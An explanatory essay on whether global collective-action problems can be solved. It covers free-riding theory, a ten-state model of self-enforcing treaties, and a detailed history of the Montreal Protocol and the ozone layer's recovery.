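# Can global collective-action problems be solved? The evidence from ozone, nuclear weapons, population, disease and climate

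## Why states fail to act together, and what would count as success

A collective-action problem arises when each party does better by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. Neighbours who share a well can face one, and so can firms that want the same tariff. The problem is harder among states because many of the dangers that governments care about cross every border. A country that cuts its greenhouse-gas emissions or stamps out a virus also protects the others, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call a benefit that reaches every country, contributor or not, a global public good. Enjoying the benefit without contributing is called free-riding. Inside a country, the government can tax everyone to pay for a public good, but no government has that power over states.

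Nonetheless, some dangers of this kind have receded. Smallpox no longer circulates, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer has fallen to a small fraction of its peak, but climate change continues. Whether the successes are a good guide to the failures depends partly on why states fail to act together and partly on what counts as a success.

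### Common interests and common pastures

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and all of them agree about the goal. Economists and political scientists had long assumed that groups act on common interests much as individuals act on personal ones. Olson's later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. A farmer has no reason to pay dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, because he gets the higher price whether or not he pays, and his dues alone are most unlikely to decide the matter.

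Collective action gets harder as groups grow. If all members are identical, each gets a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for a group of ten, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the farther it will fall short" of the best supply of the shared good. He argued that a small group may provide the good through bargaining, but a large one needs coercion or what he called selective incentives, meaning rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed its share. Trade unions, for example, have often made membership a condition of employment.

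Olson also saw that in an unequal group, a member with a large enough stake may provide some of the good on its own, which leaves the smaller members no reason to add anything. He suggested that this "exploitation" of the great by the small could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of the United Nations and NATO. The world has nearly 200 states, which on Olson's reasoning is far too many for voluntary action, but a handful are big enough that their own share of a benefit may justify the expense of providing it.

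The American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives the whole proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so that his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture. Pollution is the same problem in reverse: people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something useful out, and each polluter finds that his share of the damage costs him less than cleaning up would. A community can divide a pasture into private plots, but nobody can easily fence the air, so Hardin concluded that only coercive laws or taxes would protect it. (He applied the argument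 to births as well, and wanted coercion there too.)

Real herders, unlike those in Hardin's essay, often talk to one another and make rules. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and four co-authors reviewed three decades of research prompted by the essay and concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable". One example is the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional system, in which groups hold the land in common and move between seasonal pastures. Russia and China imposed state-owned collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided the pasture among households. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture and more than a third of the Chinese pasture had degraded, compared with a tenth of the Mongolian. The countries differ in much besides their property rules, so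 the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that state control and private ownership are the only alternatives to ruin.

Ostrom's team also screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources to find those with enough detail to compare. *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom's Nobel lecture, reports that 18 of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where. These proportions are not success rates for commons in general, because they depend on which cases scholars had documented in enough detail, but they do suggest that the tragedy of the commons is not inevitable. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, users who monitored one another, cheap ways of settling disputes, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated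 offences.

Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in an article on the website Econlib that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. Ostrom could largely have accepted that version. The remaining disagreement is about who can manage a commons, and here the global cases look less favourable than the local ones. No one can exclude a country from the atmosphere the way villagers can exclude strangers from a pasture. Villagers also know each other, and in Ostrom's successful cases the government above them recognised their right to make rules, whereas states have no government above them. Ostrom and colleagues warned that global commons bring new difficulties, largely because of their size and complexity.

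### Ten states and a shared benefit

A small model shows what happens when states can negotiate but nobody can force them to keep a bargain. In it, ten identical states face a common danger, and each can make one unit of effort against it. A state that makes this effort gives up 9, and every state, including that one, gains 2.

A state that acts alone receives 2 and pays 9, so it loses 7. If all ten act, each receives 20 and pays 9, for a gain of 11 each and 110 in total. But whatever the other nine do, each state is better off by 7 if it holds back, because it saves 9 and gives up only 2. If the rest act, it gains 18 by free-riding and 11 by contributing. So without an agreement, no state acts and none gains anything. This is a ten-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

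In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member should gain by leaving and no outsider should gain by joining. In the standard version of the theory, members do what is best for the members as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

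In the ten-state example, a unit of effort by one member is worth 2 to every state. With four members, each unit is worth 8 to the group, less than its cost of 9, so they would not act. With five members it is worth 10, and they do. Each member then receives 10 and pays 9, for a gain of 1, while the five outsiders receive 10 each and pay nothing. This agreement is stable. If a member left, the remaining four would stop acting, and its own gain would fall from 1 to 0. If an outsider joined, it would receive 12 and pay 9, so its gain would fall from 10 to 3. Together the ten states gain 55 out of a possible 110.

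If each unit of effort brings every state 4 instead of 2, three members are enough to make action worthwhile, since 3 × 4 = 12 exceeds 9. Each member gains 3 and each of the seven outsiders gains 12, for a total of 93, compared with 310 under full cooperation. The table also includes a case in which the benefit is so small that action is worthwhile only if every state takes part.

| Benefit of one unit to each state | States that sign | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total won | Total possible |
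|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | none outside | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 55 | 110 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 93 | 310 |

Cooperation captures a smaller share of the possible gain when more is at stake: all of it in the first row, half in the second and 30 percent in the third. When the good is more valuable, fewer members are enough to make the cost worthwhile for themselves, and every other state can safely stay out. Between the second and third rows, the gain achieved rises from 55 to 93, but the gain forgone rises much faster, from 55 to 217. Cooperation also captures a smaller share when there are more states. With 190 states and the original figures, five members would still be enough, and they would secure less than 3 percent of the gain from full cooperation. The problem would disappear only if the benefit to a single state exceeded 9, because each state would then gain by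 acting alone.

These figures are deliberately simple. Barrett's models more realistically let the cost of effort rise as a country does more, and their results are more pessimistic. In a worked example published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), ten countries with no agreement each make some effort and gain combined net benefits of 38,000. Full cooperation would raise this to 200,000. The self-enforcing treaty has three members and raises the total to 57,200, achieving about 12 percent of the possible improvement.

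Researchers have since spent three decades testing how far this pessimism depends on the assumptions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In the basic models, a stable treaty typically has two or three members. Treaties can be larger in models where countries differ, but mainly because they add countries that suffer little from the pollution and do little to reduce it.

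Whether a country stays in an agreement depends largely on what it expects the other members to do if it leaves. The standard theory assumes that they will readjust. Another school assumes that any departure brings down the whole agreement, and under that assumption a treaty of all countries can hold. In the ten-state example, a state in a full agreement gains 11 by staying. A state that leaves gains 18 if the other nine carry on and nothing if they all stop, so the second school's result depends on whether the threat to stop is credible.

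### What repetition and punishment can change

The most serious objection to the model is that states meet repeatedly. Suppose the ten states face the same choice every year, and each promises to stop acting for good if any other cheats. A cheat gains 7 in the first year and loses 11 in every year after that. Even a government that valued each year at only half the year before would lose overall by cheating. Game theorists have proved more generally that the threat of future punishment can sustain full cooperation if the players are patient enough and expect to meet again, a result known as the folk theorem.

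Punishing a cheat also hurts the states that punish. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) objects that the folk theorem assumes the parties cannot renegotiate, when in practice they often do. If one state cheats and the nine loyal states carry out their threat, each of the nine gets nothing. If they forgive the cheat and keep cooperating without it, each still gains 9 a year. They therefore have a strong reason to renegotiate and drop the punishment, and a state that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. Barrett notes that the folk theorem survives renegotiation with two players, but that with three or more it may be impossible to design a self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation. He reaches what he calls a depressing conclusion, that cooperation is often harder to achieve where it would bring the largest gains, because deterring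 free-riders then takes stiff penalties, which are often not credible.

Field and laboratory evidence suggests that repetition alone does little to sustain cooperation. Ostrom found no community that relied on the theory's all-or-nothing threat; successful groups monitored one another and imposed modest sanctions on rule-breakers. In a standard experiment, four students receive twenty tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith surveys the results in *Preventing Deterioration in International Cooperation For Global Justice*. Contributions start at a middling level, well above what pure self-interest would predict, then decline from round to round towards full free-riding. Letting the players talk beforehand makes a great difference. Lawford-Smith accepts that comparing students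 with states is controversial, but argues that states share the features that matter, such as having interests and being able to act on their intentions.

If withdrawing the shared good is a poor punishment, states can look for a separate one. In the ten-state example, any state can gain 7 by leaving a full agreement, so a charge of more than 7 for leaving would keep all ten in. Grabisch and colleagues also find that a charge for leaving can enlarge the stable coalition in their model. The usual candidate is a restriction on trade, as in proposals for climate clubs, whose members would penalise outsiders at the border. But someone has to impose the charge, and Barrett points out that trade sanctions may also harm the countries that apply them, so they work only if those countries would really go through with them.

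### Five kinds of global public good

Everything so far concerns an aggregate-effort good, whose supply depends on the sum of all contributions. Limiting climate change is an example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2010) distinguishes this class from other global public goods, where states face different incentives. Four of the examples here, including climate, are his and appear in the Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

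Deflecting an asteroid is a single-best-effort good, which one capable party can supply for everyone. A large country that expected to be hit would pay the entire cost without waiting for a treaty. This is a pure case of Olson's unequal group, and some experimental evidence supports it. In one set of experiments that Lawford-Smith describes, groups included a member who stood to gain more from the good than its whole cost. In 63 percent of cases, that member contributed enough to provide the good alone.

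Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because supply depends on the party that does least. As long as the virus circulates in one country, it can return to the others. Suppose that in the ten-state example each state received its benefit of 20 only if all ten acted. A state that expected the other nine to act would then gain 11 by joining them and nothing by holding back, so it would have no reason to free-ride. But a single state that is at war, or too poor to run a vaccination campaign, can prevent eradication. Giving that state money and help is more useful than penalizing it.

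Some public goods depend on states not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. Barrett calls this mutual restraint. It may need no budget, but every state capable of the act has to refrain, even in a crisis when it sees an advantage in going first. If the forbidden activity is easy to hide, the parties also need verification, a way to find out whether the others are keeping the agreement.

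Coordination problems are the easiest collective-action problems to solve. Countries gain from using the same system of international time, for example, and once most of them do, no country has a reason to depart from it. They may disagree over which standard to adopt, but they do not need to enforce it.

The classes are less distinct in practice because a treaty can change states' incentives. If members restrict trade with outsiders, for example, a state may want to join once enough others have. Joining then resembles a coordination problem, even though reducing the harm still depends on everyone's combined effort.

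### Tractability and three tests of success

These distinctions matter to people who compare global problems to decide where extra money or work would do the most good, many of them in the effective-altruism movement. They usually consider how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning what share of it a given increase in effort, such as a doubling, would remove. Someone who thinks that states can never overcome free-riding will put the tractability of climate change or nuclear proliferation close to zero, and may prefer to work on something else however large the danger. Past successes are the main evidence against that view.

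They are hard to use as evidence of tractability, because tractability concerns what the next increase in effort would achieve, and the historical record mostly contains totals. In the ten-state example, the first four signatures achieve nothing and the fifth brings 55. Someone judging the effort after four signatures would call the problem hopeless, and someone averaging over all five would miss that a sixth state has no reason to sign.

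It is also a mistake to measure success by the treaty itself. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate agreement has to attract wide participation, secure compliance and require deep cuts, all at once. Achieving only one or two of these is easy. Governments can unanimously agree to a treaty that requires almost nothing of them, and then they free-ride by all doing too little. A claim that states have solved a collective-action problem should therefore pass three tests that do not depend on how many states signed a treaty.

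One test of success is whether deaths, emissions or warheads are falling, or at least staying well below the level that informed people feared. The choice of measure matters, because a gas can go on doing damage long after factories stop releasing it. For rare catastrophes the trend is a weak guide, because a long run of years without disaster can reflect luck as well as good management.

It is harder to establish what would have happened without the action or agreement. States have an excellent record of complying with the treaties they sign, but Barrett notes that this has more than one possible explanation. Custom and reputation may hold them to their word, or they may sign only what they would have been content to do anyway. If each state's own benefit in the ten-state example were 10 instead of 2, all ten would act without a treaty. If they signed one, all would participate and comply,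 and the harm would fall, but the treaty would have changed nothing. An agreement can also seem to fail because the harm is still growing, even though the harm would have grown much faster without it.

The last test is whether the result endures. A problem is contained if its harm stays well below what people feared, though it could return. Once a virus is extinct, states need to cooperate on little beyond guarding the remaining laboratory stocks, whereas restraint over a weapon lasts only if every government that has it keeps choosing restraint. A small change may also end an agreement that looks settled. In the treaty of five, each member gains only 1, so if the cost of a unit of effort rose from 9 to anything above 10, the members would stop acting, and the states would have to find a sixth signatory and begin again.

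## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres above the ground, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. A thinner layer leads to more skin cancer and eye damage and harms crops and plankton. In the second half of the twentieth century, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, began to destroy this ozone. The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987, first limited the production of these gases and later ended most of it.

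In theory, protecting the ozone layer was a hard collective-action problem. *Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes ozone protection as very nearly a pure public good. Like a stable climate, it is an aggregate-effort good. The theory of self-enforcing agreements would predict a treaty with few members or shallow cuts. Instead, the Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, and they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

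### How CFCs destroy ozone

Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. That made them safe to use in a kitchen, but it also lets them survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which sets off two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving a molecule of ordinary oxygen, then gives that atom to a stray oxygen atom to form a second. Because the chlorine comes out unchanged, a single atom can repeat the cycle many thousands of times before another reaction locks it into a harmless compound. Bromine, which comes from fire-extinguisher gases called halons and from the pesticide methyl bromide, destroys ozone in the same way, and each atom destroys more of it than a chlorine atom does.

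The damage is worst over Antarctica. In winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from its harmless compounds back into active forms, and when the sun returns in spring the ozone disappears within weeks. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, gives this as the reason the size of the "ozone hole" depends on the weather as well as on the amount of chlorine. The hole closes when the vortex breaks up, and opens again the next year. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, some for about a century, so the hole was bound to keep forming after factories stopped making them.

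### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* arguing that CFCs would release ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and CFC manufacturers disputed the theory.

Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. These bans were cheap, because other propellants worked about as well. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and industrial cleaning, and by the mid-1980s world production was growing again. The science had also become less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 percent of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4 percent.

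International talks were slow. The countries that had banned CFC sprays proposed that everyone else do so. The European Community, which had spare factory capacity, proposed a limit on capacity. Each side's proposal would require almost no change on its own part. The talks produced the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed its members to research and the exchange of data but not to any cuts. Florian Jehn, in a blog essay on the treaty's history, argues that it was still useful because states could settle how to monitor and cooperate before they had to argue about limits.

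In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted a loss on that scale. The discovery made international talks on protecting the ozone layer more urgent, but the cause was still in dispute when delegates met in Montreal in September 1987. Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole that month, but their measurements, which tied the loss to chlorine, came out only after governments had signed the protocol and agreed to the first cuts.

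The cuts were modest. Industrial countries would freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, reduce it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998, and freeze halons as well. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait another ten years. If the parties had stopped there, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising.

They met again in London in 1990, and then repeatedly.

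| Year and place | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | Industrial countries to end CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000; a fund for developing countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End of CFCs brought forward to 1996; limits on methyl bromide and on HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes |
| 1997, Montreal | Licences for imports and exports, to curb smuggling; a date for ending methyl bromide |
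| 1999, Beijing | Limits on HCFC production |
| 2007, Montreal | End of HCFCs brought forward by ten years |
| 2016, Kigali | Cuts in HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The last of these, the Kigali Amendment, extended the treaty beyond protecting the ozone layer. Manufacturers adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to replace CFCs and HCFCs because they contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) lists the required cuts in HFCs as 85 percent by 2036 in industrial countries, 80 percent by 2045 in most developing countries, and 85 percent by 2047 in the rest. So far 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat estimates that HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment,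 and that the cuts should avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

### What the treaty did to a state's incentives

The protocol's staged cuts made it easier to join. The initial freeze required little, so a government could ratify before its industry had a substitute for every use. Chemical companies knew from the schedule of later cuts when a market for substitutes would open, so they had a reason to develop them.

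A second obstacle is the fear of acting alone. In the ten-state example of the previous section, a state that makes the effort by itself loses 7. The Montreal Protocol removed that risk by binding nobody until at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Enough states ratified in time for it to enter into force on 1 January 1989. Such a threshold does not deter states from free-riding, however.

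The trade restrictions dealt with that. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but later judged this impractical. From 1993, any CFCs that a member exported to a non-member counted against the exporter's own limit. Each country that joined therefore left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Jehn observes that outsiders could barely obtain CFCs once the main producers had signed.

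In the ten-state example, a ban like this works only if enough states have joined. If two states are members, an outsider loses little by being cut off from them, so it stays out. If nine are members and the tenth would lose more than 7 from the ban, it does better by joining. Membership is therefore stable with either a few states or all of them, and the threshold helped move the treaty towards full membership.

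In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that this threat, unlike many trade sanctions, was credible. Without a ban, factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold CFCs back to the members. That would have undone the members' cuts and taken business from their own firms, so they had a selfish reason to enforce the ban. There is little direct evidence because the parties hardly ever had to use it. South Korea, the usual example, had begun to make its own CFCs but also exported cars and electronics, and it joined in 1992.

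Poor countries objected to the cost. China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators, stayed out of the protocol in 1987. The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

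The ten-state figures show why donors might pay. Suppose that five states already act, and a sixth would have to spend 9 to gain 2. If the five cover 8 of the 9, the sixth gains 1 by taking part. Its effort is worth 2 to each donor, or 10 to the five together, so they gain 2 after paying the 8. The donors still have to agree on how to share the bill, which is itself a smaller collective-action problem.

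The rules for tightening the treaty were unusual too. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. But the parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts in a gas already on the list, and the new dates bind every party, including those that voted against. A government that dislikes the result can only leave the treaty, and then it faces the trade ban.

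Russia tested the system in 1995, when it announced that it could not end CFC production on time. The other parties offered money to close its factories and recommended limits on its exports in the meantime. Production ended in 2000, several years late.

### Rival explanations of the success

In its 1988 analysis of the rules for carrying out the treaty, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that they would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin-cancer deaths into the twenty-second century. The agency estimated that if the United States made the same cuts and no other country did, the cost would still be $21 billion and the benefit would be $1,373 billion.

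Estimates that reach so far ahead are uncertain, and they depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. But the policy would have been worth its cost even if the estimated benefit of acting alone were sixty times too high. The ozone problem was therefore closer to Olson's unequal group, in which one member has enough at stake to act whatever the others do, and the world's largest economy hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma.

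*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Sunstein uses these numbers to argue that the United States led on ozone because its own analysts expected enormous gains at a small cost. This fits the politics of the time. Ronald Reagan's administration was generally hostile to environmental regulation, yet it pushed for deep cuts, and the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0. The same figures may also explain why the United States wanted a treaty instead of simply acting alone, since cuts by other countries would bring it a further $2,200 billion at no extra cost.

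Other countries had less to gain. India's population is less prone to skin cancer than America's, and in the 1980s its government had more urgent uses for its money. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the worldwide benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at only about twice the worldwide cost, not counting health benefits. That is a good return, but far below 170 to 1, and it would not have stopped a small country from leaving the work to others. Barrett's explanation is strongest here, because American self-interest can account for American cuts but not for universal membership, which required the trade ban and the fund.

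Another explanation credits the chemical industry, especially DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Jehn writes that the company pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell the substitutes. These cost more than CFCs, so they would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business. But the order of events suggests that DuPont followed as much as it led. It endorsed international limits in 1986, after a lawsuit had made it likely that the US government would otherwise regulate only American firms. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

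That sequence supports the account of Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, who gave most of the credit to scientists and diplomats in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Epstein and colleagues summarise a more exact account by the political scientist Edward Parson, in which scientific assessments became authoritative enough to persuade governments to act. The treaty then brought industry engineers into panels that judged which substitutes were ready, and the parties could change the rules quickly in response to the panels' findings. Companies kept finding that they could do without CFCs sooner and more cheaply than they had said. Electronics firms, for instance, had used one CFC to clean circuit boards, and some found they could switch to water-based cleaning or skip the step.

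Benedick took part in the negotiations, so he was likely to see their importance, and good diplomacy could not have made the cuts cheap. But the explanations mostly concern different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. American interests and the ozone hole got the treaty started. Trade restrictions and money persuaded reluctant countries to join, and falling costs made it possible to turn a 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out. Epstein and colleagues likewise conclude that success probably came from many factors interacting, including the small number of major producers, and caution against drawing general lessons from one case.

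### The world without the treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production grew by 3 percent a year. Compared with 1980, that world loses 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Severe loss near the poles lasts all year instead of one season. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

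CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the treaty slowed global warming. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) also accounts for the harm that ultraviolet light does to plants. With the same 3 percent growth, damaged vegetation and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, and most of that carbon would be in the air as carbon dioxide. The extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 0.8°C and the CFCs themselves by another 1.7°C, or about 2.5°C in total.

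Both studies describe a world with no controls at all, not just one with no treaty. Several countries had restricted spray cans before 1987. On the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from making the treaty's cuts even if no other country had, and a growing ozone hole would surely have frightened other rich countries into acting. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the reductions countries made between 1986 and 1989 fitted what each would have done voluntarily. They suggested that the early treaty was more symbolic than cooperative.

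However, their evidence covers only the early, easy cuts. It does not cover the complete phase-out, or China and India, where most of the growth would have come. If only the rich countries had given up CFCs and developing countries had built their own CFC industry, ozone loss would have been smaller than in the models but probably still large. The treaty's effect therefore lies between zero and the modelled figures, and is closer to the modelled figures for the later decades than for the first.

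### The illegal CFC-11

From 2010 the ban on making CFCs for uses that release them covered the whole world. CFC-11 had been a standard gas for making insulating foam. Its concentration in the atmosphere should have kept falling steadily, but in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. Old refrigerators and foam could not plausibly account for the rise.

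Differences between measurements in the two hemispheres, and pollution reaching the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. In 2019 a group led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol located the source more precisely, using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 spiked there when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers ran weather models backwards and traced the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

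China's government inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 annual global CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their 2008–2012 average, and most of the excess emissions from eastern China had stopped. Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) had calculated in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* that a decade of such production could delay the hole's disappearance by a few years.

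The violators were firms evading their own government's law, which makes this an easier case than a state violating the treaty. Even so, the treaty's reporting system, which relies on countries to report their own production, did not catch them. Scientists discovered the violations only because they measured the air independently and two of the measuring stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Much of the world has no such station, and nobody has identified where the rest of the increase came from.

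### Legal emissions and slower recovery

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol has delayed the ozone layer's recovery less than lawful emissions have. Scientists track recovery with a combined measure of the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. In 2006 they expected this measure to return to its 1980 level over the mid-latitudes in 2049, but by 2022 the expected date was 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that a team led by Megan Lickley traced part of the 17-year delay to better estimates of how long the gases last, rather than to any change in emissions. Much of the rest comes from old equipment that holds more CFCs than expected, and from chemicals that factories are still allowed to make.

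The Montreal Protocol exempts feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting substances that a factory uses up in making something else. In the 1990s the treaty's technical panel estimated that well-run plants let only 0.5 percent of their feedstock escape. The panel also expected feedstock production to shrink, because the main feedstock, carbon tetrachloride, was used to make CFCs, which the treaty was phasing out.

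Neither expectation held. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. It also reports that about 3.6 percent of production leaks, seven times the assumed share, and that the figure for carbon tetrachloride is 4.3 percent. Some of the growth comes from the production of plastics, including one used in electric-car batteries. Some results from the treaty's own success, because manufacturers need carbon tetrachloride to make the gases that are replacing HFCs under the Kigali Amendment.

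The study projects that if leakage had dropped to 0.5 percent in 2024, chlorine and bromine over the mid-latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2066. At today's leakage rates they return in 2073, a delay of 7 years (range 6 to 11). The projection assumes that growth in most feedstocks levels off after 2034. If all of them kept growing at the past decade's rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. Ending feedstock emissions altogether would gain only one year over the 0.5 percent case, so the parties could avoid nearly all of the delay by requiring plants to meet the 0.5 percent rate that the panel once assumed. IISD (2025) reports that the parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree.

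The treaty has other, older gaps. American farmers used methyl bromide to sterilise soil, especially for strawberries, and Jehn describes how they won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", which delayed the end of its use by several years. The treaty has never covered nitrous oxide, which comes largely from agriculture and also destroys ozone, or the solvent dichloromethane. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* reports that China's emissions rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. If world emissions of dichloromethane stayed at the 2019 level, the Antarctic ozone layer would recover about five years later than if there were none.

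### A small hole in 2025 and a large one in 2026

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint scientific assessment every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued. Outside the polar regions, ozone recovers sooner than chlorine falls, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026, scientists at NOAA and NASA still considered the ozone layer on track to recover later this century.

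The last two Antarctic springs seem to give conflicting evidence about whether the ozone layer is recovering. In 2025 the hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s. WMO (2026) measures its depth by the mass of missing ozone, which peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. A year later NOAA ranked the hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at the season's height, more than twice the area of the United States.

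The chemicals cannot explain that swing. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to its level before the hole appeared, or little more than 1 percent a year. Weather changes much faster. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) quotes the US scientists' finding that a weak polar vortex kept the air warmer in 2025 and probably made the hole smaller. In 2026 the waves of air that normally disturb the vortex were weak, so it grew unusually large and enclosed more cold air. *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* explains that wildfire smoke and volcanic eruptions also affect the hole.

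Comparing years with similar weather gives better evidence of recovery. With the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000, the same vortex would have opened a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger (roughly 2.5 to 5 million square kilometres), according to Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research. The hole has also tended to form later in the season. Because weather affects the hole's size, a single year's hole is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working.

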